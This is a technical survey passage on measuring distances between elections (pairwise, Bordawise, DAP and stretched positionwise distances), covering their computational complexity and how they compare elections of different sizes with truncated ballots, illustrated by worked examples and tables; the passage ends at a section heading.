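Two elections can have the same position matrix even though only one of them has a Condorcet winner, because the matrix leaves out head-to-head comparisons. The pairwise distance, which Szufa and colleagues introduced alongside the positionwise distance in 2020, starts from those comparisons. For any two candidates c and d, let M(c, d) be the number of voters who rank c above d. These counts make up the election's majority table. The tables for E (votes a b c, b c a and b a c) and E' (x y z twice and y x z once) are:

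| E | over a | over b | over c | E' | over x | over y | over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 2 | x | – | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | – | 3 | y | 1 | – | 3 |
| c | 1 | 0 | – | z | 0 | 0 | – |

The pairwise distance is the smallest total difference between the two tables over all candidate matchings σ:

PAIR(E, E') = min [ sum over all ordered pairs (c, d) of |M(c, d) − M'(σ(c), σ(d))| ].

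If we match a with y, b with x and c with z, the tables differ on only one comparison: two voters prefer a to c, while all three prefer y to z. The counts for the reverse preference also differ by 1, so the total is 2. No matching gives 0, because E has one unanimous comparison and E' has two, so the pairwise distance is 2.

The pairwise distance is a pseudometric, for the same reason as the positionwise distance. It also gives a lower bound on the number of swaps. One swap of neighbours in one vote reverses one comparison and so changes two entries of the table by 1 each. Hence

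pairwise ≤ 2 × isomorphic swap.

For E and E', the two sides are equal. In general, the pairwise distance can be much smaller, because differences between votes can cancel out in the totals. It also does not count elementary steps, even roughly. Boehmer and colleagues conjecture that the shortest chain of its smallest steps between two elections can exceed the distance by an arbitrarily large factor.

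### McGarvey's theorem

We can draw the majority comparisons as a network, with a point for each candidate and an arrow from x to y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x. McGarvey proved in 1953 that every such network, with at most one arrow between any two points, comes from some election. For each arrow from x to y, one adds two voters, where c₁ to cₖ are the other candidates:

- x y c₁ c₂ … cₖ
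- cₖ … c₂ c₁ x y

Both voters prefer x to y, and they disagree about every other pair, so the arrow from x to y has a margin of 2 and every other pair has a margin of 0.

There are at most m(m−1)/2 arrows, so m(m−1) voters are enough. Later work, reviewed in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017), reduced this number. Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 voters are enough, which for ten candidates means 12 instead of 90. Erdős and Moser reduced the number to the order of m/log m in 1964, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Bachmeier and colleagues found by computer search that five voters are enough for every network without ties on up to ten candidates.

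The construction can also produce margins of chosen sizes. Repeating a pair of votes produces any even margin. If the margins are all odd, one starts with a single arbitrary vote, and the amounts left to add are then all even. According to the handbook chapter *Weighted tournament solutions*, a set of margins comes from some election exactly when all of them are even or all of them are odd.

### Why the summary is still hard to compare

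Like the swap distance, the pairwise distance is computed over pairs of candidates, so the amount that matching two candidates adds to the distance depends on how the others are matched. The assignment algorithms that compute the positionwise distance therefore do not apply.

The problem is closely related to approximate graph isomorphism. *Graph Similarity and Approximate Isomorphism* (Grohe, Rattan and Woeginger, 2018) studies how to align the points of two networks so that as few connections as possible are present in one and missing in the other. McGarvey's construction turns a version of this problem, in which the connections are arrows, into a comparison of elections. If one election has fewer voters, adding pairs of opposite votes can make the numbers equal without changing any margin. Each arrow without a counterpart then adds exactly 2 to the total difference between the tables,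 so the pairwise distance is twice the smallest possible number of such arrows.

The pairwise distance is hard to compute because computing it can settle whether a network contains a route that follows the arrows and visits every point exactly once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. A network with m points and q arrows can be compared with a simple chain of m − 1 arrows. If the route exists, the chain fits on top of it, leaving q − (m − 1) arrows unmatched. If not, more arrows remain unmatched. The pairwise distance between the corresponding elections is therefore 2(q − m + 1) exactly when the route exists.

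Grohe and colleagues give this argument for undirected networks. They also prove that their problem remains NP-hard when both networks are trees. *Graph Similarity Based on Matrix Norms* (Gervens and Grohe, 2022) shows hardness even for trees in which every point has only a few connections.

Even checking whether the pairwise distance is 0 is at least as hard as Graph Isomorphism. The reduction replaces each edge of an undirected graph with a new vertex that has arrows to the edge's two endpoints, then applies McGarvey's construction. Two elections built this way have pairwise distance 0 exactly when the original graphs are isomorphic. Testing whether two elections are isomorphic is easy, because matching one vote in the first election to a vote in the second determines how all the candidates correspond. The majority table omits individual votes, so discarding information makes the test harder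 here. A polynomial-time approximation of the pairwise distance within any factor would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for Graph Isomorphism, because the approximate answer must be 0 exactly when the true distance is 0.

The distance from identity (ID) is hard to compute for another reason. If every voter in ID ranks c above d, the two entries for this pair are n and 0. Each differs from the corresponding entry of another election by the number of voters there who prefer d to c. The smallest sum of these differences over all matchings of the candidates is therefore twice that election's Kemeny score, which is itself hard to compute.

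The pairwise distance from ID is twice the isomorphic swap distance from ID, so head-to-head counts lose no information about this distance, but they don't make it easier to compute. Computing either distance amounts to computing the Kemeny score, which was already known to be hard with four voters. Bachmeier and colleagues proved that it is also hard with seven.

*Map of Elections* reports that an integer program can compute the pairwise distance in practice for up to about 20 candidates. At that size, the program has more than 144,000 variables, nearly all of which stand for combinations of two matches, each between a candidate in one election and a candidate in the other.

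### Tables that belong to no election

McGarvey's theorem does not specify the number of voters, n, but a majority table does, because M(c, d) + M(d, c) = n. Having to match this number makes it much harder to recover an election from the table.

Suppose a table of head-to-head counts for two voters has a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of a, each by 2 to 0. No election can produce this table, because both voters would have to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no ranking allows. McGarvey's construction produces the same three margins with six voters, two for each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, so that each comparison ends 4 to 2.

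Boehmer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given majority table comes from any election is NP-complete. They start from an exact cover problem. There are 3t items and 3t groups of three items, with each item in exactly three groups, and the question is whether some t groups contain every item exactly once. The table they build works as follows:

1. There is one vote for each group. It ranks a first marker candidate, then the group's three items, then a second marker and, further down, all the other items. Additional candidates force any election with this table to separate the items in the same way.
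2. One more candidate, d, must be below the first marker in exactly t votes, below each item in exactly one vote, and never below the second marker.
3. An item can therefore be above d only in a vote for a group that contains it, and only in one of the t votes where d is below the first marker. Since this must happen once for each item, the groups for these t votes form an exact cover.

Conversely, an exact cover shows where to put d in each vote. So an election with the required table exists if and only if the cover problem has a solution.

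Researchers can design a position matrix first and look for votes that produce it later. A majority table designed this way may not belong to any election, and no fast algorithm can check this for every table unless P = NP. If two elections have equally many voters, the average of their majority tables does belong to an election, because pooling their votes gives an election whose head-to-head results, expressed as fractions, are those averages.

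### The Bordawise distance

The sum of a candidate's row in the majority table is the candidate's Borda score, since a candidate gets one point from each voter for each rival ranked lower. Boehmer and colleagues used these scores to define the Bordawise distance, which they meant to be as simple as possible while still meaningful. One sorts each election's scores from highest to lowest and takes the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two lists:

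BORDA(E, E') = emd(sorted scores of E, sorted scores of E').

In E, candidates b, a and c have scores of 5, 3 and 1. In E', x, y and z have scores of 5, 4 and 0. Moving one point from third place to second turns E's scores into those of E', so the distance is 1.

After counting the scores, a computer only has to sort two lists of m numbers and compare their running sums, which is easy even for thousands of candidates. It does not have to search for a matching between the candidates of the two elections.

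Swapping two neighbours in a vote transfers one Borda point from one candidate to the other. The Bordawise distance weights this transfer by the number of places between the two candidates in the sorted list of overall Borda scores, so with ten candidates the weight can range from 1 to 9. Where in the vote the swap takes place does not affect the weight.

Boehmer and colleagues counted how many small elections each summary can distinguish:

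| Candidates | Voters | Different elections | Told apart by majority table | Told apart by Borda scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 42 | 25 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 111 | 50 | 37 |
| 4 | 4 | 762 | 200 | 76 |
| 4 | 5 | 4,095 | 513 | 131 |

Position matrices do better at every size, but they do not capture everything that majority tables do. Boehmer and colleagues show this with three elections of six voters each. The distances from the one that contains every ranking of a, b and c once to the other two are:

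| Compared with all six rankings | Positionwise | Pairwise | Bordawise | Isomorphic swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c, b c a, c a b, twice each | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| a b c, c b a, three times each | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A position matrix or a majority table is enough to determine the Borda scores, so two elections at distance 0 under either the positionwise or the pairwise distance are also at Bordawise distance 0.

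### Score lists that belong to no election

Borda scores are easy to compute, but deciding whether a given list of scores comes from any election is NP-complete. Two necessary conditions are easy to check: the scores must add up to n·m(m−1)/2, and the t highest-scoring candidates together cannot have more points than they would if they filled the first t places in every vote. Unless P = NP, no set of quickly checkable conditions can settle every case.

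The difficulty already appears with two voters. In a 2004 study of machine scheduling, Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether m given numbers can each be split into two parts so that the first parts contain each of the numbers 1 to m once and so do the second parts. Subtracting 1 from every part turns the first parts into one voter's Borda points and the second parts into the other's. Boehmer and colleagues use this correspondence in their proof. They also give an algorithm that needs about m^(2m+1)·n steps, which is feasible only for very few candidates.

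### Every election lies between ID and UN

Under the Bordawise distance, every election lies on a shortest path from ID to uniformity (UN), where all rankings are equally frequent. In other words, its distances from ID and UN always add up to the distance between these two. Boehmer and colleagues prove this by following the effect of single swaps, but the running sums of the sorted scores also show why. With three candidates and three voters, they are:

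| | Best candidate | Best two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| UN | 3 | 6 | 9 |

ID has the largest possible running sums, because its best t candidates fill the first t places in every vote. UN has the smallest, because the average score of the best t candidates is never below the average for all candidates. The running sums of any election therefore lie between those of ID and UN, and the Bordawise distance adds up the gaps between two elections' running sums. Here E is 2 from ID and 4 from UN, which are 6 apart.

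An election's distance from ID therefore determines its distance from UN. The distance from ID measures only how strongly the voters as a whole separate the candidates by score. On the map that Boehmer and colleagues drew with this distance, the elections form a long, thin band. They attribute its curvature to the drawing algorithm.

Elections at the same point between ID and UN can still differ. Three voters can produce the Borda scores 5, 2, 2, where one candidate stands out, or 4, 4, 1, where one falls behind. Both elections are at distance 3 from ID and 3 from UN, but at distance 2 from each other. The Bordawise distance is therefore useful for comparing how scores are spread among the candidates, but it cannot show why the scores are close together.

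The pairwise distance has the same property for many elections, but not all. If the majority comparisons contain no cycle, some ranking agrees with every strict majority. The Kemeny score then counts only the minority in each comparison, and the distances from ID and UN add up exactly to the distance between ID and UN. With a cycle, any ranking must go against some majority, and the sum is larger. For the election with a b c, b c a and c a b twice each, the distances are 16 from ID and 6 from UN, a total of 22, while ID and UN are only 18 apart. The pairwise distance can therefore be used to detect majority cycles, unlike the Bordawise distance.

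### When UN and AN may count as the same

Both distances are 0 between UN and antagonism (AN). In UN, any two candidates appear in either order equally often. In AN, half the voters prefer one of the two and half prefer the other. So in both elections every head-to-head comparison is a tie, and every candidate has a Borda score of n(m−1)/2. The same is true of any election in which each vote can be paired with its exact reverse.

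The problem affects more than these two extremes. Group-separable elections, for example, can be generated by arranging the candidates in a tree and letting each voter reverse each branching with probability 1/2. Any two candidates then appear in either order equally often on average, whatever the shape of the tree, so these elections are close to UN under both distances. *Map of Elections* compared elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters, where the average Borda score is 225. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 18.45 for group-separable elections, preferences on a circle, impartial culture and one spherical model, and 76.71 for all other models. On the map based on the pairwise distance, the whole area of elections with balanced scores collapses onto UN, although the rest roughly resembles the map based on swaps.

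Boehmer and colleagues consider the failure to separate UN from AN a serious weakness. They are right for a general measure of similarity, since even with three candidates and six voters the two elections are 4 swaps apart out of a possible 9. But ignoring the difference is defensible when only majority margins decide the outcome, as under the Borda, Kemeny and maximin rules, which all produce a complete tie in both UN and AN. The majority table is enough to determine whether such a rule elects a clear winner, or whether an election contains a majority cycle. The Bordawise distance is defensible for the narrower purpose of studying Borda scores and the gaps between them.

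Even then, the defence applies only to the votes as given, not to random samples from them. If we draw three voters from a large AN electorate, at least two come from the same camp, so the majority comparisons follow that camp's ranking and contain no cycle. Three voters drawn from UN with three candidates produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%.

Treating UN and AN as the same is misleading for rules that use more than margins. Under plurality, all candidates tie in UN, while in AN two candidates share all the first places. When a committee of two is elected from three candidates, it can include every voter's first choice in AN, but in UN it always leaves out the first choice of a third of the voters.

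## Comparing elections of different sizes and with incomplete votes

Every distance described so far requires both elections to have the same number of candidates, and the isomorphic distances also require the same number of voters. Real elections often differ in both. PrefLib, a public database of preference data, treats each Formula 1 season as an election in which the races are votes and the drivers are candidates. One season has 45 drivers and 11 races, and another has 24 drivers and 21 races. Drivers who do not finish a race are not ranked in that vote. In the Irish general election of 2002, the constituencies in PrefLib had 9 to 14 candidates and about 30,000 to 64,000 voters, most of whom ranked only their top few candidates. Such a vote, with some candidates in strict order and all the others tied below them, is called top-truncated.

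Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, list the usual workarounds: filling in the missing parts of votes, deleting candidates until all elections have the same number, and drawing a fixed number of votes at random. Each workaround can change the distances between elections.

- **Filling in.** Suppose two voters rank the same favourites and leave the same ten candidates unranked. Completing both votes at random puts them 22.5 swaps apart on average. Completing both in the same order makes the voters agree about candidates on whom neither gave an opinion.
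- **Deleting candidates.** In stratification (ST), the voters agree only on which half of the candidates is better. Deleting the worse half leaves uniformity (UN), where every ranking is equally frequent.
- **Sampling voters.** A sample of 100 votes from antagonism (AN), with its two equal and opposite camps, will often split 55 to 45. With ten candidates, that alone puts the sample 225 swaps from AN, a tenth of the largest possible distance.

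### Swaps and places when votes contain ties

To use truncated votes as they are, a distance between votes needs a rule for ties. One option is to count 1 for each pair of candidates that the votes rank in opposite orders and a penalty p for each pair that only one of them ties. The triangle inequality requires p to be at least 1/2, because the votes a b and b a are 1 apart and each is p away from a tie between a and b. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) credits the measure to Ronald Fagin and co-authors, who proved that it is a metric for every p from 1/2 to 1. In earlier work on lists of top items, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar showed in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003) that those of their measures that are not metrics still satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality and stay within constant factors of a true metric.

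Faliszewski and colleagues set p to 1/2, in line with Kemeny's rule for ties.

To compute the Spearman distance between incomplete votes, each unranked candidate must be given a place. Averaging gives each one the mean of the remaining places, while a pessimistic rule puts each one in last place. In *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) compare the votes a b d f and b c a in an election with six candidates. The candidates' places differ by a total of 10 under averaging and 12 under the pessimistic rule. Duchin and Tapp prefer the pessimistic rule because it lets them build the distance from small changes to a ballot, such as swapping two candidates or adding one at the end.

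### What no extension can do

Ideally, a distance for elections of any size would agree with an established distance when the sizes are equal, and would be 0 between elections that obviously have the same structure. Faliszewski and colleagues apply the second condition to only three kinds of election. Any two identity elections (ID), in which all votes are the same, should be at distance 0, however many candidates and voters they have, and so should any two AN elections and any two UN elections. The elections must have at least three candidates, because AN and UN are the same with two.

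They prove that no extension of either the isomorphic swap distance or the positionwise distance meets all three conditions. The swap distance here is the total number of swaps divided by its maximum, n·m(m−1)/4, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The proof for the swap distance compares AN with UN:

1. With three candidates and six voters, they are 4 swaps apart out of a possible 9, so the distance is 4/9.
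2. With four candidates and 24 voters, they are 44 swaps apart out of a possible 72, so the distance is 11/18.
3. If the two AN elections are at distance 0 from each other, and so are the two UN elections, the triangle inequality makes 4/9 and 11/18 equal, which they are not.

The conditions on AN and UN therefore conflict even without the one on ID. Using a different scale for each number of candidates would remove that conflict, but not the conflict among all three conditions. ID and UN are at distance 1 in both sizes, so the ratio of the AN-UN distance to the ID-UN distance changes from 4/9 to 11/18. Rescaling cannot remove this difference because it multiplies both distances by the same factor.

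### Two ways to extend the swap distance

The simplest extension adds the missing candidates to the smaller election and ties them at the bottom of every vote. Another deletes randomly chosen candidates from the larger election and takes the average distance over all possible deletions. To compare them, take two elections with three voters each, which Faliszewski, Sornat and Szufa (2021) use in *The Complexity of Subelection Isomorphism Problems*:

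| Voter | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | w x y z |
| 2 | b a c | y w x z |
| 3 | c b a | z w y x |

Adding a candidate d at the bottom of each vote in G gives a distance of 1/3. The best matching pairs d with x, who needs two swaps to reach the bottom of the first vote in H, one in the second and none in the third. That makes 3 swaps out of a possible 9.

Deleting w or x from H leaves a copy of G. Deleting y or z leaves an election one swap away from G. The average distance is half a swap out of a possible 4.5, or 1/9.

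Both methods have serious faults. Adding candidates creates artificial agreement, since every voter ranks the added candidates last, and elections that started with few candidates form a separate cluster on a map. Deleting candidates breaks the triangle inequality. For example, suppose an election has six voters, two each with the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. This election is at distance 8/9 from ID with three candidates but only 2/3 from ID with two, although the distance between the two ID elections is 0. Faliszewski and colleagues found such violations to be common in tests with 4 and 8 candidates.

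Both methods require isomorphic swap distances, which are hard to compute. Adding candidates requires one, and deleting them requires one for every possible deletion, so reducing eight candidates to four requires 70.

### Stretching the positionwise distance

Position columns are easier to adapt. Faliszewski and colleagues lay the places of a vote along a line of length 1, so that first place covers the top third with three candidates and the top quarter with four. They spread the share of voters who rank a candidate at a place evenly over that part of the line. The distance between two matched candidates is then the least total movement of voter share along the line needed to turn one spread into the other. They call this the Wasserstein distance, and it is closely related to the earth mover's distance used for elections of equal size.

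To make the numbers of candidates equal, they copy each column until both elections have as many columns as the least common multiple of the two numbers. G and H need 12, so each candidate in G gets four copies and each candidate in H gets three. The costs are:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| b | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.264 |
| c | 0.319 | 0.125 | 0.153 | 0.042 |

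The matching with the smallest average distance pairs the copies of a with two copies of x and two of y, those of b with three of w and one of y, and those of c with three of z and one of x. That average is 0.088. Since the largest possible distance is about 1/3, G and H are roughly a quarter of the maximum distance apart.

This distance satisfies the triangle inequality and can be computed in polynomial time. Copying can still require many columns, such as 39,800 each for elections with 199 and 200 candidates. All UN elections are at distance 0 from each other, but some pairs of ID elections and some pairs of AN elections are not. For example, ID with three candidates is at distance 7/72, or about 0.097, from ID with four, which is more than the distance between G and H.

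The distances between the reference elections also show why the impossibility result covers this case. With an even number of candidates m, UN is 1/6 − 1/(6m) from AN and 1/3 − 1/(6m) from ID. (The paper prints 1/3 − 1/(3m²) for ID, which is the value under the earth mover's distance. The conclusion is the same.) Both values change with m, and so does their ratio. An extension therefore cannot treat all UN elections as the same and also all ID or all AN elections as the same, unless one rescales the distance separately for each number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues, however, write that their result leaves room for such an extension.

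### Comparing elections by three numbers

The other proposal, DAP, defines a new distance instead of extending an existing one. It represents each election as a point with three coordinates between 0 and 1: diversity, agreement and polarization. The distance between two elections is the straight-line distance between their points.

For a pair of candidates, agreement is the margin between them or the number of voters who tie them, whichever is larger, divided by the number of voters. The election's agreement A is the average over all pairs. The other two numbers use Kᵢ, the total swap distance from each vote to the nearest of i votes chosen from the election so as to make this total as small as possible. With T = n·m(m−1)/2,

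D = (2/5) × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄ + K₅) / T,

P = 2 × (K₁ − K₂) / T.

Polarization is high if two representative votes describe the electorate much better than one. Diversity is high if most voters are far from the nearest representative vote even when there are five of them.

| Election | D | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AN | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| UN, many candidates | close to 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
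| G | 0.178 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| H | 0.178 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

G and H differ only in agreement, because all voters in H prefer w to x while no comparison in G is unanimous. Their DAP distance is 1/9.

The three numbers need to be computed only once per election, not once per pair, which makes large collections manageable. Finding the best representatives exactly is hard in general (there are 61 million ways to choose five votes out of 96), so Faliszewski and colleagues approximate the values with a local search.

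The next table compares the four distances. The middle columns show whether each distance is always 0 between two elections of the same reference type.

| Distance | Triangle inequality | ID | AN | UN | G to H | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, adding candidates | Yes | No | No | No | 0.333 | 1 |
| Swap, deleting candidates | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.111 | 1 |
| Stretched positionwise | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.088 | About 0.33 |
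| DAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.111 | About 1.4 |

Relative to its largest value, DAP puts G and H about 8% apart and the stretched positionwise distance about 27%.

DAP's failure with UN matters for small elections. With three candidates, UN has a diversity of 0.42 and a polarization of 0.56, because for any two opposite rankings, every other ranking is one swap away from one of them. UN is therefore closer to AN (at distance 0.50) than to UN with very many candidates (at distance 0.80). PrefLib contains many elections with three to five candidates, and a DAP map may show these as more polarized than larger elections of the same kind.

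Describing an election with only three numbers also loses a lot of information. Suppose one election has the votes a b c d and b a c d, and another has a b c d and a b d c. The two voters disagree about first place in the first election and about last place in the second. Both elections have the same diversity, agreement and polarization, so their DAP distance is 0.

### What an unranked candidate means

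The two new distances treat truncated votes differently. DAP assumes that the voter considers all unranked candidates equally bad, while the positionwise distance assumes that the voter has an unreported order over them and that every possible completion is equally likely.

The difference can be very large. Suppose there are 20 candidates and each voter names only a single favourite, with every candidate named equally often. The positionwise calculation gives each candidate a share of 1/20 at every place, so the election is at distance 0 from UN. But 90% of the voters tie any given pair of candidates, so DAP gives an agreement of 0.9, a diversity of 0.17 and a polarization of 0.01. This puts the election only 0.2 from ID, although the voters are as divided as they could be over who should win.

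A real case with a similar cause is a Minneapolis election in which write-in votes produced nearly 500 candidates, most of whom were ranked on very few ballots. By DAP, the generated election closest to it comes from a model that copies earlier votes, set so that the second vote has about a 78% chance of repeating the first.

### Tests with generated elections

Faliszewski and colleagues tested the two distances on pairs of elections of the same kind but different sizes, for which a good distance should stay near 0. For each of several probability models and each number of candidates from 8 to 24, they generated 100 pairs of elections with 192 voters each. One election in each pair had 16 candidates and the other had the chosen number. Measured as a share of the largest distance in their main datasets, DAP's values were clearly smaller overall than those of the positionwise distance. The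 positionwise distance did well for impartial culture, as expected, since it treats all UN elections as the same. DAP's values grew slowly as the number of candidates rose to 100, reaching a little over 10% for impartial culture and a little over 6% for elections in which voters and candidates are random points in space and voters prefer nearby candidates.

A second test compared complete elections with their truncated versions, using 25 elections with 16 candidates and 192 voters from each model. When voters kept at least the top half of their rankings, the positionwise distance from the original was below 20% of the largest distance, and below 10% for most models. The DAP distance was below 5%, except for impartial culture (up to 15%) and AN (up to 30%).

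AN moves so far because leaving candidates unranked creates ties. If both camps rank only their top eight of 16 candidates, each pair within the same half is ranked by one camp and tied by the other. Agreement then rises from 0 to 0.23 and polarization falls from 1 to 0.77, even though the voters' preferences are unchanged.

Truncation distorts comparisons more when it removes candidates from anywhere in the vote, as happens in Formula 1 when a leading driver breaks down. For elections generated by a model whose votes cluster tightly around one ranking, removing half the candidates at random moved the elections by about half of the largest distance under both measures. DAP's advantage also disappeared when voters stopped at random points in their rankings or lost random candidates. DAP is therefore best supported for ballots that all stop at the same rank, and less well supported for Formula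 1 results.

### A map of PrefLib

An earlier map of PrefLib by Boehmer and colleagues used elections cut down to 10 candidates and 100 complete votes. With DAP, Faliszewski and colleagues could include elections with 3 to about 2,600 candidates and 4 to about 64,000 voters. They took at most ten elections from each dataset so that large datasets would not dominate. For some elections, including the Irish ones, they still used sampling, estimating diversity and polarization from 20 samples of 500 votes.

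The area near AN is empty on the map, so strongly polarized elections are rare in PrefLib. Political elections and surveys occupy roughly the same area. Sports competitions are in a separate area, and nearly all of them are closer to ID than to UN, with figure skating the closest to ID. The two Formula 1 seasons mentioned above have agreement values of 0.71 and 0.61 and are 0.16 apart, a small distance given how much they differ in size.

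Elections with more than 200 candidates had to be left out of the positionwise map of the same data. Many elections are much closer to UN on this map than on the DAP map, including political elections in New South Wales and Glasgow, where voters often rank only a few candidates. Whether such an election looks disordered or fairly united therefore depends partly on how one interprets a blank space on a ballot.

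### Looking for one election inside another

A different approach is to ask whether deleting some candidates and voters from a larger election can produce a copy of a smaller one. If so, the larger election contains the smaller one. Faliszewski, Sornat and Szufa study this question and the problem of finding the largest election that two given elections both contain.

Testing whether one election contains another and finding the largest common part of two elections both take polynomial time if only voters may be deleted, by the same method as the test for isomorphism. Both problems are NP-complete if candidates may be deleted. Testing containment becomes easy if one knows which candidates correspond, but finding the largest common part remains hard even if one knows how all candidates and all voters correspond.

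Finding the largest common part of two elections is NP-hard even when their candidates and voters are already matched, because one still has to decide which candidates to delete. Any network can be turned into two such elections, with its points as the candidates in both and one pair of matched voters for each point x. One voter in the pair ranks x just below all the points not connected to it, and the other ranks x just above them. Their votes agree only after deleting x or all of those points. The candidates that survive in a common part are therefore all connected to one another, and finding the largest such group in a network is a classic NP-hard problem.

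Containment is useful for recognising structure. For example, an election is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of two small forbidden elections. But containment is a poor guide to similarity. UN with four candidates and 24 voters contains ID with three candidates and four voters, because deleting any candidate leaves four copies of each ranking of the other three.

The share of voters in the largest common part is a better measure when both elections have the same number of candidates. When they also have the same number of voters, the number of voters outside the common part equals the isomorphic discrete distance, so this measure is just as coarse. Faliszewski and colleagues computed this share for elections with 50 voters, using 1,000 pairs for each combination of models. With four candidates, elections from different models had much in common, but the overlap fell sharply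 with seven and ten. With ten candidates, elections generated by scattering votes around a central ranking shared only about 2% of their votes with ID, or one or two voters out of 50.

### Dividing voters and candidates into fractions

Unequal numbers are less of an obstacle if a candidate can have several partners. Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2020), in *CO-Optimal Transport*, compare two tables of numbers by matching their rows and columns at the same time, in fractions if necessary. For elections, the rows are voters, the columns are candidates and the entry X(i, k) is the place of candidate k in vote i. The distance is

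min [ sum over all i, j, k, l of |X(i, k) − X'(j, l)| · P(i, j) · Q(k, l) ],

where P distributes the voters of one election among those of the other, and Q does the same for the candidates. All voters in an election have equal weight, as do all candidates, and the weights add up to 1.

If the elections have equal size, some optimal solution matches voters one to one and candidates one to one. The result is then the isomorphic Spearman distance divided by nm, so computing it exactly is NP-hard. Redko and colleagues alternate between improving P with Q fixed and improving Q with P fixed. Each step is an ordinary transport problem and the total never increases, but the procedure can stop at a suboptimal solution. They tested the method on image data and clustering tasks, not on elections.

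When two elections have different numbers of candidates, the distance between them can depend on how the places are numbered. If the places are numbered 1 to 3 in one ID election and 1 to 4 in another, the two elections are 1/2 apart. If the places are instead numbered by the midpoints of equal thirds and quarters of a line of length 1 (1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8), the distance is 7/72, the same as under the stretched positionwise distance.

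On this second scale, G and H are 0.141 apart. One best solution pairs each voter in G with the voter of the same number in H. It matches three quarters of a with x, three quarters of b with y and three quarters of c with z, and matches w with the remaining quarters. Deleting w from H gives the same main matches, a with x, b with y and c with z. The stretched positionwise distance, which allows a different pairing of the voters for each candidate, matches w entirely with b.

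An election and a copy with every vote doubled are at distance 0, because each voter can be split evenly between the two duplicates. Redko and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the distance is always positive when the sizes differ. Different numbers of candidates always give a positive distance on either scale, since three places cannot match four exactly, so this method too fails to treat all ID elections as the same.

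## Pairs of elections that the distances order differently

When two elections have equal numbers of candidates and voters, and every vote is complete, all the distances apply and their results can be compared directly. Three candidates and six voters are enough for the distances to order pairs of elections differently. The elections X, Y and Z below come from Boehmer and colleagues, and W is X with one vote changed.

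| Election | Votes |
|---|---|
| X | a b c; a c b; b a c; b c a; c a b; c b a |
| Y | a b c, b c a and c a b, twice each |
| Z | a b c and c b a, three times each |
| W | a b c twice; b a c; b c a; c a b; c b a |

X is uniformity (UN) for three candidates, and Z is antagonism (AN). The choice of distance determines which of W, Y and Z is most similar to X.

### The distances from X

X contains every ranking once, so renaming the candidates leaves it unchanged. Every candidate matching therefore gives the same total, and we don't need to search for the best one.

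The **swap distance** between X and Y is 3. They share one copy each of a b c, b c a and c a b. The other votes in X are a c b, b a c and c b a, and each is one swap from one of the remaining votes in Y (a b c, b c a and c a b respectively). The distance cannot be lower, because only three votes can match exactly. The distance between X and Z is 4, since three votes of X must become a b c and three must become c b a. Turning a b c, a c b and b a c into a b c takes two swaps, and turning the other three into c b a takes two more. W is one swap from X.

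**Positionwise distance.** In both X and Y, every candidate comes first, second and third twice each, so the distance between them is 0. Every column is (2, 2, 2), with running sums 2, 4, 6. In Z, the columns of a and c are (3, 0, 3), with running sums 3, 3, 6, and the column of b is (0, 6, 0), with running sums 0, 6, 6. The running sums differ from those in X by a total of 2 for a, 4 for b and 2 for c, so the distance from X to Z is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. In W, one voter has moved b up a place and c down a place, so the distance from X to W is 2.

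Every head-to-head comparison in X is a 3 to 3 tie. In Y, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2, so all six entries of the table differ from X's by 1 and the pairwise distance from X is 6. In Z, the two camps cancel out and every comparison is also tied 3 to 3, so the distance is 0. In W, only the comparison of b and c differs from X's, at 4 to 2, so the distance is 2.

The Bordawise distance between any two of X, Y and Z is 0, because all three candidates have a Borda score of 6 in each election. In W the scores are 7, 6 and 5, so the running sums are 7, 13 and 18 instead of 6, 12 and 18, and W is at distance 2 from each of X, Y and Z.

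| From X to | Swap | Positionwise | Pairwise | Bordawise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The swap distance puts W nearest to X, then Y, then Z. The positionwise distance gives the order Y, W, Z, and the pairwise distance gives Z, W, Y. The Bordawise distance ties Y and Z and puts W farthest from X, although W differs from X by the smallest possible change.

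The distances respond to different features of the votes. Y lacks half of the possible rankings, and the missing ones would have cancelled its majority cycle. The pairwise distance detects this cycle, but the positionwise distance does not, because each candidate still takes each place equally often. In Z, all six voters rank b second. The positionwise distance detects this, but the pairwise distance does not. The Bordawise distance detects neither feature because it compares only the candidates' average positions. The swap distance detects both, but its value does not show which feature is responsible.

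For elections of this size, the distance between X and Z is 44% of the maximum under the swap distance, 50% under the positionwise distance and 0% under the pairwise distance.

The swap and pairwise distances can order elections in opposite ways even with only three voters. Suppose the starting election is a b c, a c b, b c a. The election a b c, b c a, c a b is one swap away, but it has a majority cycle and is at pairwise distance 2. The election a b c, b a c, c a b is two swaps away, but it is at pairwise distance 0 because it has the same majority table as the starting election, up to the names of the candidates.

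### Formulas for the compass elections

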